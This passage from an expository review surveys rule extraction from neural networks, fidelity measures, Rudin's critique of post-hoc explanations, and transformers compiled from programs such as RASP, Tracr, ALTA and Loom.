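Later work kept TREPAN's basic scheme and varied its parts. Dancey's *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008) used newer tree-learning techniques and, on 16 datasets, again obtained more accurate trees than learning from the data directly. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe two other variations. Distillation methods fit the tree to the network's probabilities, which show how close each decision was, instead of to its final answers. Local methods such as LORE explain a single decision by querying the network only on inputs similar to that case.

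*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) replaces the tree learner with evolution. (An older method that reads rules from the weights has the same name.) The program starts with 100 rule sets and changes and recombines them over 200 generations, favouring those that most often give the same answer as the network. A condition may compare a feature with a number or with another feature. When several rules apply, their weighted votes decide the answer, and a default rule covers cases where no other rule applies.

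Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using networks with two hidden layers. They trained on typical patients and held back those with extreme values to see how well each model extrapolated. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with the middle 80 percent of the data counted as typical.

| Dataset | Network, typical | Rules, typical | Network, extreme | Rules, extreme |
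|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100.0 | 94.7 | 75.9 | 90.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.8 | 90.0 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Diabetes | 74.9 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

The rules were more accurate than the network on extreme patients in all three datasets, and Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that the rules capture general principles. This result is a problem if the rules are meant to explain the network. Their accuracies differ by 15 points on the extreme breast-cancer cases, so the rules must contradict the network in at least 15 percent of those cases. The paper reports the rules' accuracy, but not how often they agreed with the network on the test data.

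Rewarding short rule sets cut the average number of conditions for breast cancer from 38.6 to 1.5, while accuracy on typical patients stayed at 94.7 percent. Such a short rule set is easy to check, but it also suggests that this task hardly needs a neural network.

In a third experiment, the program had no access to the original data and drew each feature's value at random from its range. Accuracy on typical patients fell in all nine comparisons, by about four points on average. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the drop to the evolutionary search copying the network's unreliable answers for kinds of input it had rarely seen. They drew only as many random inputs as there were original examples, although the network could have labeled more.

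Language models are harder to query in this way. Text has no fixed list of features for rules to test, as medical records do, so someone must first decide what the rules may mention. Randomly generated text would also be mostly nonsense. Kodavanti and colleagues leave networks that process sequences to future work. They suggest that rules for embeddings, the vectors into which a network converts its inputs, could eventually help people understand large language models.

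### Same answers, different computation

Extracted rules can match a network's answers without using the same information as the network. Suppose that in the lamp data, bulbs are broken in all damp rooms and in no others. The network may have learned to rely on *damp*, while the extracted tree tests *broken*. The two agree on every example in the data, but if someone replaces the broken bulb in a damp room, the tree predicts light and the network predicts darkness.

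Only a query about a damp room with a working bulb can reveal the difference, and the data contain no such room. Unrealistic queries caused TREPAN's error about telephone lines, but they are also needed to show which of two related features a network uses. A method that tests the network only on realistic inputs describes its behaviour in practice but may give the wrong reason for it.

Queries also cannot recover a network's intermediate steps. Two networks that answer every query the same way yield the same tree, even if one has a unit for *powered* and the other has only memorised combinations of inputs. TREPAN can therefore describe which sequences a KBANN network classifies as promoters, but it cannot return a corrected version of the expert's rules for the minus-35 region.

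## How faithful extracted rules are

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list four other measures of a rule set's quality:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the rules give the correct answer.
- Consistency is how similar the rules' answers remain when someone retrains the network and extracts rules again.
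- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules. Researchers usually estimate it by counting rules and conditions.
- Completeness is the share of inputs that at least one rule covers.

Accurate rules can be unfaithful. Suppose a network classifies 100 DNA sequences as promoters or non-promoters and gets 90 right. Two rule sets extracted from it also get 90 right:

| | Rule set 1 | Rule set 2 |
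|---|---|---|
| Network and rules both right | 90 | 80 |
| Only the network right | 0 | 10 |
| Only the rules right | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the rules | 90% | 90% |
| Fidelity | 100% | 80% |

The second rule set contradicts the network on every sequence that the network gets wrong, so it cannot help anyone understand those mistakes.

If the network has accuracy a and the rules have accuracy b, fidelity can be anywhere from a + b − 1 to 1 − |a − b|. The width of this range depends only on the higher accuracy, and the range is narrow only when that accuracy is close to 100 percent. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) treats similar accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. Its best network was 96.3 percent accurate and the extracted rules were 94 percent accurate, so their fidelity was between 90.3 and 97.7 percent. For typical diabetes patients, Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracies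 of 74.9 percent for the network and 72.0 percent for the rules, so fidelity could be anywhere from 46.9 to 97.1 percent.

### The 1993 measurements

Towell and Shavlik measured how often their extracted rules agreed with KBANN networks, both overall and separately for examples the networks got right and examples they got wrong. The table gives agreement in percent.

| Task and method | Overall | Network right | Network wrong |
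|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86 | 87 | 38 |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93 | 95 | 31 |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87 | 90 | 24 |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99 | 98 | 10 |

M-of-N extraction was more faithful than SUBSET on both tasks and produced far fewer rules than SUBSET's 300-plus per task. To print a readable set of SUBSET rules for promoters, Towell and Shavlik had to limit the search so tightly that the rules misclassified about a quarter of the training examples.

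All the figures in the table come from training examples, so they do not measure how closely the rules follow the network on new sequences. At least one number in the last row must be wrong. Overall agreement is a weighted average of the two figures to its right, so it cannot be 99 percent if they are 98 and 10. If the networks were right on about 95 percent of the training promoters, as the SUBSET row implies, M-of-N's 98 and 10 percent would give an overall agreement of about 94 percent.

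The last column matters most to someone looking for a network's faults. A promoter network has only two answers, so rules that disagree with a wrong network are right. The M-of-N rules therefore gave the right answer for about 90 percent of the training promoters that the network misclassified, which means they usually could not have shown a biologist why the network was wrong. This figure is based on only four or five mistakes per network.

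### Why rules can be more accurate than their network

On new splice-junction sequences, the M-of-N rules were slightly more accurate than the networks they came from, although the difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik attribute it to overfitting by the networks. As in the MONK's problems, extraction removes weak links that reflect chance patterns in the training examples.

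Towell and Shavlik's best evidence comes from the promoter task. In an earlier round of tests, the extracted rules had also been more accurate than the networks. After Towell and Shavlik changed the training method to reduce overfitting, the networks improved while the rules stayed about the same, and the rules' advantage disappeared. The gap between training and test accuracy was also smaller for the rules than for the networks.

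When extracted rules are more accurate than the network, their fidelity falls, because every mistake they correct is a disagreement with it. The gain may also have little to do with what the network learned. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules to copy a network trained on breast-cancer data. On extreme cases, the rules were 90.9 percent accurate, 15 points higher than the network. But rules that the same program evolved from the original diagnoses, without a network, reached 89.2 percent, so most of the advantage came from using rules at all. The advantage also depended on the cut-off for an extreme case. When the middle 95 percent of the data counted as typical, instead of the middle 80 percent, the network was more accurate than the rules on the remaining cases, at 98.7 percent compared with 93.3 percent.

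### Fidelity on new examples

TREPAN's trees, which averaged 9 to 12 tests, agreed with their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 percent of test examples. Craven and Shavlik did not report agreement separately for the examples the networks got wrong, but readers can calculate it from the published accuracies because each task has two possible answers.

On promoters, for example, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3 percent of sequences, and in each disagreement exactly one of them was right. The network's accuracy was 3.0 points higher, so it alone was right on 8.65 percent of sequences and the tree alone on 5.65 percent. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent in total. The tree therefore repeated the mistake on 3.75 percent, or 40 percent of the network's errors. The same calculation for all four tasks gives these agreement rates in percent:

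| Task | Overall | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 95 | 90 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 90 | 40 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 95 | 58 |
| Voting | 95.9 | 97 | 83 |

TREPAN's trees reproduced far more of the networks' mistakes than the M-of-N rules did, though the tasks and networks differed. This may be because TREPAN learns from all the network's answers, including the wrong ones, whereas M-of-N extraction deletes groups of links that the network does not need to classify its training examples correctly.

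For deeper networks, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with DeepRED, REM-D and a single decision tree trained on the network's outputs for the training examples. The table gives fidelity on test examples, in percent.

| Task | Single tree | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, with eight irrelevant inputs | 53.0 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| Breast cancer, subtype by tissue staining | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
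| Breast cancer, subtype by tissue structure | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 85.4 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.1 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 94.6 |
| Recognising 26 letters | 60.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 55.7 |

ECLAIRE's use of hidden layers made a large difference only on the exclusive-or task. Neither relevant input is informative on its own in that task, so the tree learner found no useful first test and produced no rules. On the next four tasks, ECLAIRE was at most two points more faithful than the single tree. On MAGIC, it was two points more faithful but used 396 rules, compared with the tree's 58.

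The letter network was 95 percent accurate, but ECLAIRE's 1,219 rules agreed with it on little more than half of the test examples. DeepRED and REM-D did no better than guessing randomly among the 26 letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because, with many classes, few examples satisfy any one intermediate rule, and decision trees learn poorly from such unbalanced data. When they let ECLAIRE learn rules from the inputs as well as the hidden layers, fidelity rose to 64.7 percent and the number of rules to 1,842.

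High fidelity can also mean little, because rules can easily match a network if it nearly always gives the same answer. In the tissue-structure task, 91.3 percent of patients belong to one class, so a single rule that always named that class would have been more accurate than both the network (91.2 percent) and ECLAIRE's rules (88.9 percent).

*Bern2Edge* (2026), a system for running networks on small devices, reports a fidelity of 91.8 percent for MAGIC, higher than the published results for earlier methods. But its rules come from a different kind of network, built from Bernstein polynomials, so the gain may mean that these networks are easier to describe. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, the rules were 84.5 to 87.2 percent accurate, slightly better than the networks. However, the rules were scored only on the examples that some rule covers, while the networks were scored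 on all of them.

### Error and complexity, layer by layer

A single fidelity figure for a deep network does not show where the rules go wrong. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured this one layer at a time. For each unit they studied, they chose an activation level above which it counts as on, did the same for the units that feed it, and searched for the M-of-N rule with the lowest value of

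    error + β × complexity

The error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, and β sets the penalty for complexity. Complexity depends on how many conditions the rule would contain if written out as ordinary rules. "2 of 3", for example, becomes three rules with two conditions each, or six conditions. The complexity is the logarithm of this count divided by the logarithm of the largest count possible for that unit. For a unit with 128 inputs, a 3-of-9 rule has a complexity of about 0.06 and a 45-of-90 rule about 0.7.

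The main test used networks that recognise handwritten digits. They have two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. Rules described the output layer well. With no penalty, they were 99.6 percent accurate at a complexity of 0.7, and a small penalty cut the complexity to 0.06 while accuracy fell only to 98.7 percent. For comparison, each output unit should be on for about one image in ten, so a rule that it is always off would already be right about 90 percent of the time. (The text of the paper gives an average error of 0.013 percent for this layer, which is probably meant to be 1.3 percent.)

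The inner layers were much harder to describe. In one network's second layer, rules with a complexity of 0.18 still had an error of 6.6 percent, and the third layer was worse. Some error remained no matter how complex the rules became. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many inputs are individually too weak to include in a rule but together have a large effect on the unit. Even in a small promoter network with 25 hidden units, the rules matched the hidden units only 89 percent of the time.

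These figures are also higher than they would be for an explanation of a whole network, because each rule received the true activations of the layer below. If the rules were chained, errors in each layer would carry over into the next. If nine conditions are each right 94 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all nine are right only 57 percent of the time.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also replaced the output layer with rules and tested both versions on 1,000 images altered to fool the network. The original network classified none of them correctly, while the version with rules classified 376 correctly. The researchers see this as a sign that rules may be more robust. But the rules therefore contradicted the network on at least 37.6 percent of these images, although they described its output units almost perfectly on ordinary ones, so fidelity depends on the test inputs.

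### The difficulty of finding and checking rules

The decision trees that Nguyen and colleagues build from ReLU networks match the networks exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". The difficulty is finding an exact description that is also short.

Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, showed that finding the smallest set of ordinary rules equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is this hard because a network can compute any logical formula. If no assignment of true and false makes the formula true, the smallest set of rules for when the network answers "yes" is empty. A program that always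 found the smallest set could therefore decide whether any formula can be true, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

Checking already extracted rules can be just as hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a given rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule and can be verified quickly, but proving that none exists may take exponential time. Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 for an assignment that makes the formula true. If the formula can never be true, the output stays below 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1. Checking the rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore amounts to checking that the formula can never be true.

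The result covers rules that compare single inputs with thresholds, rules about weighted sums of inputs, and M-of-N rules, so checking remains hard even when extraction is restricted to the simplest kind of condition. For rules about weighted sums, Wurm also shows that it is at least as hard to decide whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or whether it determines an answer for every input. Thrun's validity-interval analysis verified extracted rules in 1995, although Wurm writes that he knows of no earlier attempt to do so. Wurm's result means that such a method must sometimes fail to prove a correct rule or take very long.

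These results concern the worst case, and many small networks are easy to check. Testing a random sample avoids the difficulty of checking every input but gives a weaker guarantee. If the rules and the network agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on at most about 0.3 percent of inputs drawn the same way. This bound does not apply to unusual inputs, such as the altered digits.

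### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that approximate explanations should not support decisions such as those about parole or medical treatment. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation that people need alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases. Someone who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

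One can partly answer this argument by running both models on the case in question and discarding the explanation if they disagree. Rudin's other argument is harder to answer because it applies even when they agree. A rule can give a model's answers for the wrong reason, like the lamp tree that tests *broken* where the network uses *damp*. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again typically use age and criminal history but not race, which is correlated with both. A rule based on race could therefore reproduce many of the predictions and mislead a judge about what the model uses. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. She proposes calling such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

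Rudin's alternative is to train a model that people can read in the first place. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no readable model is about as accurate.

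Rudin's claim is about data with meaningful features, so it does not cover every task in this section. A decision-tree program trained directly on the letter data was 63.1 percent accurate, while the network was 95 percent accurate. Another readable model might do better than the decision tree, but the gap shows why people still want to explain networks.

The main reply to Rudin is that imperfect rules can still help people find errors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend their rules for debugging, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey in which organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. An engineer can check a suspicious rule by running the network on an input that satisfies it, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. In the racial example, changing only the recorded race and rerunning the model would show whether it uses race directly.

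Rudin objects that engineers now have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. A more specific problem is that extracted rules can't reveal network errors they don't repeat. TREPAN's heart-disease tree repeated about 90 percent of its network's errors, so reading it could reveal most of them. The M-of-N rules for promoters repeated only about 10 percent, so an engineer who relied on them would have overlooked nearly all of the network's mistakes.

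## Compiled transformers and networks that can be read as rules

KBANN and CILP compile rules into small networks built for that purpose. Since 2021, researchers have also compiled code into transformers, usually whole programs rather than lists of rules. Other researchers restrict a network during training so that people can read exact rules from it afterwards.

### Sorting in four layers

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute. Elementwise operations, such as doubling every number, change each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. *Select* and *aggregate* together correspond to an attention head. *Select* compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, *aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions,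 and *selector_width* counts the marks. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program sorts a list of different numbers:

    smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <)
    target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
    mover      = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
    sorted     = aggregate(mover, tokens)

If two numbers in the list are smaller than a given number, that number belongs in position 2, counting from 0. The program therefore counts how many numbers are smaller than each token, then fetches the token that belongs in each position.

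An attention head can only average, so counting takes a trick. Every input begins with a marker token, and the head attends equally to the marker and to all smaller numbers. If there are w smaller numbers, the marker receives 1/(1 + w) of the attention, and the next feed-forward layer converts this share back into w. For the list 30, 10, 20, the layers compute:

| Layer | Place 0 (30) | Place 1 (10) | Place 2 (20) |
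|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1: share for the marker | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Feed-forward 1: target position | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2: token that belongs here | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Feed-forward 2: nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The program fails when the list contains equal numbers. In the list 10, 10, 20, both tens have target position 0, so position 1 receives nothing. Adding a tiny multiple of each token's position to its value before the comparison fixes this.

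Weiss and colleagues' compiler worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they still had to train a network to carry it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that writes the weights directly. It builds a graph of the program's operations, lists the values each variable can take, and translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block. It then assigns the blocks to layers by the longest path from the input to each operation, much as KBANN assigns levels to its units. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the vectors that pass between layers, so variables can't interfere with each other.

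The translation is not always exact. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) notes that Tracr needs a maximum input length and only approximates some elementwise operations. It defines a more restricted language, C-RASP, that compiles exactly. Smolensky, who devised tensor product binding, later presented a language for transformers in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024).

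### ALTA and the return of rule units

Tracr's feed-forward layers work as lookup tables. A table that checks whether five letters form a known word needs an entry for each of the 26^5 combinations, or about 11.9 million. The language and compiler ALTA (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of rules instead, so 1,000 rules are enough for a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

Each ALTA rule has its own hidden unit, which turns on when all the rule's conditions hold. This is the design that KBANN and the Dresden group used in the 1990s. One of Shaw and colleagues' examples determines whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own digit as its *parity*, and only the first position counts as *done*. One of the rules, in the notation used for Horn clauses, is

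    parity = 1 ← done = 0, done_left = 1, parity_left = 1, parity = 0

An attention head supplies the two values from the position to the left. For the input 1, 0, 1, this rule changes the second position's parity to 1 in the first layer. In the second layer, another rule combines that 1 with the third digit and gives 0, which is correct because the number of ones is even.

ALTA can use the same weights in every layer and repeat the layer as often as the input requires, so it can run loops. This resembles the Dresden network, which feeds its output back into its input. But when no rule applies, an ALTA variable keeps its value, whereas the immediate-consequence operator drops every statement that no rule derives again.

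*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) uses an even simpler rule unit to build a transformer that runs a machine's instructions. All values are 1 or −1. A unit with k conditions has weights of 1 or −1 and adds 1 − k to its weighted sum. The result is 1 if all conditions hold and at most −1 if any fails, and a ReLU turns negative results into 0. This prevents the shortfall that builds up from layer to layer in KBANN.

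### Computers inside transformers

In 2026, several projects compiled an interpreter into network weights, so that one fixed set of weights can run many programs. In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) calculated the weights of an eight-layer transformer that carries out one machine instruction per pass. A table of 155 rows and 1,024 columns holds the program, its memory and the number of the current instruction. The transformer updates this table until the program stops. A separate compiler translates a subset of C into Loom's 22 kinds of instruction.

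Loom needs exact thresholds, which two ReLUs can provide for whole numbers:

    ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) = 1 if t ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Attention leaves small errors in the values, so the last layer moves each stored value back to exactly 1 or −1. Loom passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, and its programs include a Sudoku solver with 284 instructions. But the default version has only 64 memory slots of eight bits each. It takes about 10 milliseconds per instruction on a good graphics card, and one demonstration game needs about 500 instructions per update, so each update takes about five seconds. For interactive use, Turkcan supplies an ordinary interpreter that runs the same instructions without the transformer.

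The company Percepta built a faster system, which Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes. Its transformer interprets WebAssembly, a low-level code into which programmers can compile C, and writes out every step as text. To find the value stored at address i, an attention head compares the query (i, 1) with a key (2j, −j²) for each address j. The score is

    2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

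which is largest when j = i. Because the keys are points in a plane, the system can find the best match from their outer boundary without checking every key. The time for a lookup then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps so far. The system solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Tzamos writes both that the model "learns an interpreter" and that Percepta built machinery to generate the weights, and *Loom*'s web page lists their origin as unspecified.

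Other projects put a machine inside an existing language model. Qwenputer adds a processor to Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights, and its extension QwenPU uses that processor to run a tiny language model that writes children's stories. The larger model processes about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) reduces this to one token per character by compiling a story writer directly, without a processor in between.

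The host model's number format represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained their story writer with hard-threshold units and small integer weights, so that its sums stay within this range. These units closely resemble McCulloch and Pitts's cells, except that their weights were learned.

| System | What its weights contain | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
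| Loom | A processor with 22 instructions | 8 layers, 4.7 million weights | About 100 instructions per second |
| Percepta | A WebAssembly interpreter | 7 layers, about 64,000 weights | Over 30,000 tokens per second, at most 5 per instruction |
| QwenPU | A processor that runs a story writer | 26.7 GB with its host | About 25,000 host tokens per character |
| LM² | A story writer | 18.1 GB with a smaller host | 1 host token per character |

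LM² matched a separate integer version of its story writer in all test runs of 300 characters, but the restrictions made its writing worse. It needs 1.145 bits per character to encode new stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs, and its stories become inconsistent about their characters within a few sentences. The host's 0.8 billion weights would take up about 1.6 GB on their own, so compiling in the story writer made the file roughly eleven times larger. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that they have not shown any advantage over running the small model separately.

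The same doubt applies to compiled interpreters, since a language model can already call an ordinary interpreter. Tzamos argues that the transformer shows every intermediate step while a tool returns only an answer, but an ordinary interpreter can record its steps too. Turkcan proposes a more specific use, which he has not tested. He would build fixed safety rules into a network that interprets camera images, so that the rules do not depend on what the network has learned.

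Some researchers now do without a compiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) writes the weights from explanations of what each part should do. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent writes new capabilities into a language model's weights.

### Test cases with a known answer

So far, researchers have used compiled transformers mainly to test interpretability tools, which are meant to explain what happens inside a network. Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary trained model, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found it. For a model compiled with Tracr, the correct explanation is the program it was compiled from. A tool that examines the sorting model, for example, should find the target positions after the first feed-forward layer.

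Lindner and colleagues report that another team used Tracr in this way to evaluate a method that automatically finds the parts of a transformer responsible for a behaviour. *TracrBench* (2024) used a language model to write more test programs. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), that collection has 121 programs and another collection has 86. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) treated rule extraction as a learning task with known answers. It generated random RASP programs, compiled them into transformers, and trained a model to recover each program from the transformer's weights.

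Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, which often spread a concept over many dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic by training a compressed version of the sorting model. It stayed almost perfectly accurate but encoded the target positions differently, so the program no longer described it exactly. They regard a tool that fails on compiled models as unreliable, but one that passes may still fail on a real language model.

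### Networks trained to be readable

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen worked in the opposite direction from Tracr. They trained transformers under restrictions that keep every operation expressible in a RASP-like language, then converted the trained weights into readable code.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* does something similar for logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Its units add up their inputs and cut off the result below 0 and above 1. If all weights are 1, −1 or 0 and the bias has the right value, the unit computes exactly one logical connective:

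    x and y  =  max(0, x + y − 1)
    x or y   =  min(1, x + y)
    not x    =  1 − x

If x is 0.8 and y is 0.7, for example, "x and y" is 0.5. Ordinary training gives fractional weights, so the method gradually pulls them towards whole numbers. One of its three ways of doing this produced whole-number weights in every run on six datasets. Even with whole-number weights, a unit may not match any single connective, in which case the method substitutes the closest formula it can find.

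On the third of the MONK's problems, the network produced the formula "not (body_shape or jacket_colour)", which describes the network exactly and is 97.2 percent accurate. The network learned only part of the benchmark's rule, although the paper describes the formula as the correct rule. In the benchmark, a character is a monk if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. The formula can express only the first alternative, so it misses the 12 of the 432 characters that have an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword. These account for the 2.8 percent error.

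Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, check both whether the formula matches the network and whether it matches the intended rule. Their system, Neural NP4G, learns small circuits for relations in families and graphs. To extract a formula, it calculates the range of outputs that a circuit can give in every possible case. One circuit for "has a father" gives about −8.4 for anyone without a father and about 15.4 for anyone with one. The sign therefore always gives the right answer, and the circuit computes exactly this rule:

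    has_father(X) ← father(X, Y)

A second program then tries to prove that the formula is equivalent to the target. The proof covers families and graphs of any finite size, although the training examples had only 10 to 40 objects. Hara and Watanabe made ten attempts at each of fourteen tasks. They obtained a proved circuit in 74 of 100 attempts at the ten main tasks and 22 of 40 at four auxiliary ones, with at least one success for every task. The results varied widely:

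| Task | Proved correct, out of 10 | No errors on validation and test data, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 10 | 10 |
| Reachable within 4 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Has exactly two outgoing links | 8 | 10 |
| Uncle | 4 | 4 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 2 | 4 |
| Reachable within 6 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Sister | 1 | 6 |

A proof is a stricter check than a test. Six circuits for "sister" made no errors in tests, but the system could prove only one of them correct. The system can reuse a proved circuit in later tasks. All ten attempts at "has a sister" used the proved circuit for "sister" and succeeded.

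The main weakness is that the checking program needs to be given the target formula. Neural NP4G can therefore confirm that a network has learned a known rule, but in this experiment it could not have discovered an unknown one. KBANN's users hoped to discover unknown rules in the promoter data.

Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced logic-gate networks in 2022. After training, each unit computes one of the 16 possible true-or-false functions of its two inputs, such as "and" or "exactly one". During training, it computes a weighted mixture of all 16, with smooth versions such as a × b for "a and b". It then keeps only the function with the largest weight. The finished network is itself a logic circuit, so its rules describe it exactly and need no later proof. But the circuit can still be too large to read, as in a 2024 version that used 61 million gates to sort small images into ten classes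 with 86 percent accuracy.

NeSyFOLD, which Parth Padalkar, Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta introduced in 2023, instead fits rules after training. It takes an ordinary image network and records which filters in the last convolutional layer respond strongly to each training image. A rule learner then predicts the class from these on-off values, and the system names each filter after the objects it tends to respond to. A rule for kitchens might look like this:

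    kitchen ← stove, not bed

Such rules are short and use familiar words, but they are not guaranteed to match the network's output on new images. They also don't explain how the filters detect objects such as a stove, and a filter named *stove* may also respond to other things.

### Reading language models as rules

Some parts of trained language models do behave like rules. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the model reads "Aunt" again, these heads favour "Sally". In rule form:

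    next(B) ← current(A), earlier_pair(A, B)

A and B can be any tokens, so this rule has variables, which KBANN could not represent.

Most of a language model is harder to read because a concept can be spread over many units. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a larger set of features, each ideally standing for one concept. They usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman et al., 2025) instead describes the features of attention layers with rules. For example, one kind of rule raises the probability of "English" after "speaks" if a Canadian city appeared earlier, and another kind blocks this if the city is Montreal. Researchers can easily miss such exceptions if they look only at texts that activate a feature, because the feature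 is inactive when the exception applies.

In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, about 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most features well, counting each feature separately. Even in this small model, a typical feature needs several times as many rules as the whole promoter theory, which had 14. Exceptions were already common in the early layers, and in one of them they affected more than a quarter of features.

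Even a neuron that clearly stands for one concept, such as "Canadian city", is hard to read as a rule, because the concept gives only the rule's consequent. The antecedents are in the neuron's incoming weights, and a neuron in a large model can have thousands of them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspected that in image networks, many inputs are too weak to list individually but matter together. If the same is true of a language model's neuron, no short rule can describe when it turns on.

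## Why the approach did not scale

Researchers continued to work on both compiling and extraction, but mostly as separate topics. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviewed four decades of work and listed 132 methods for extracting knowledge from trained models and 117 for injecting it. Injection is their term for any way of making a model take symbolic knowledge into account, and compiling rules is one such way. Sorted by decade, their lists look like this:

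| Methods | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 4 | 42 | 42 | 9 | 35 |
| Injection | 1 | 6 | 6 | 64 | 40 |

These counts are rough. The reviewers looked at the first two pages of results for each search and followed up the references in earlier surveys. They also counted ordinary learners such as C4.5 as extraction methods, presumably because one can train them on a network's answers.

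Almost half of the injection methods use knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two objects by a relation. Most of the others use propositional or first-order logic, and very few use modal logic. Nearly all the injection methods target neural networks, but only nine target transformers. Some use the knowledge to structure the network, as KBANN does. Others turn the knowledge into input vectors or penalise the network during training for breaking the rules. Nearly half of the extraction methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, and the great majority produce propositional rules.

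Ciatto and colleagues found working software for 27 extraction methods and 60 injection methods. Most of it was experiment code written for individual papers, and only 10 extraction methods and 11 injection methods had reusable libraries. KBANN and CILP are among those 11 injection methods, so a lack of software does not explain why few people use them today.

The review also proposes debugging models in a loop of training, extracting rules, correcting them by hand and injecting them again. This is close to the cycle that Towell and Shavlik completed in 1993, but the review presents it as an opportunity, not as common practice.

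### Too few suitable tasks

Towell and Shavlik explained in 1993 that they used the two DNA problems because these belonged to "a small collection of real-world problems" with both an approximately correct domain theory and classified examples. KBANN also needs rules that sort examples into a few classes. The expert system R1/XCon had both rules and past orders, but its output was a complete computer specification.

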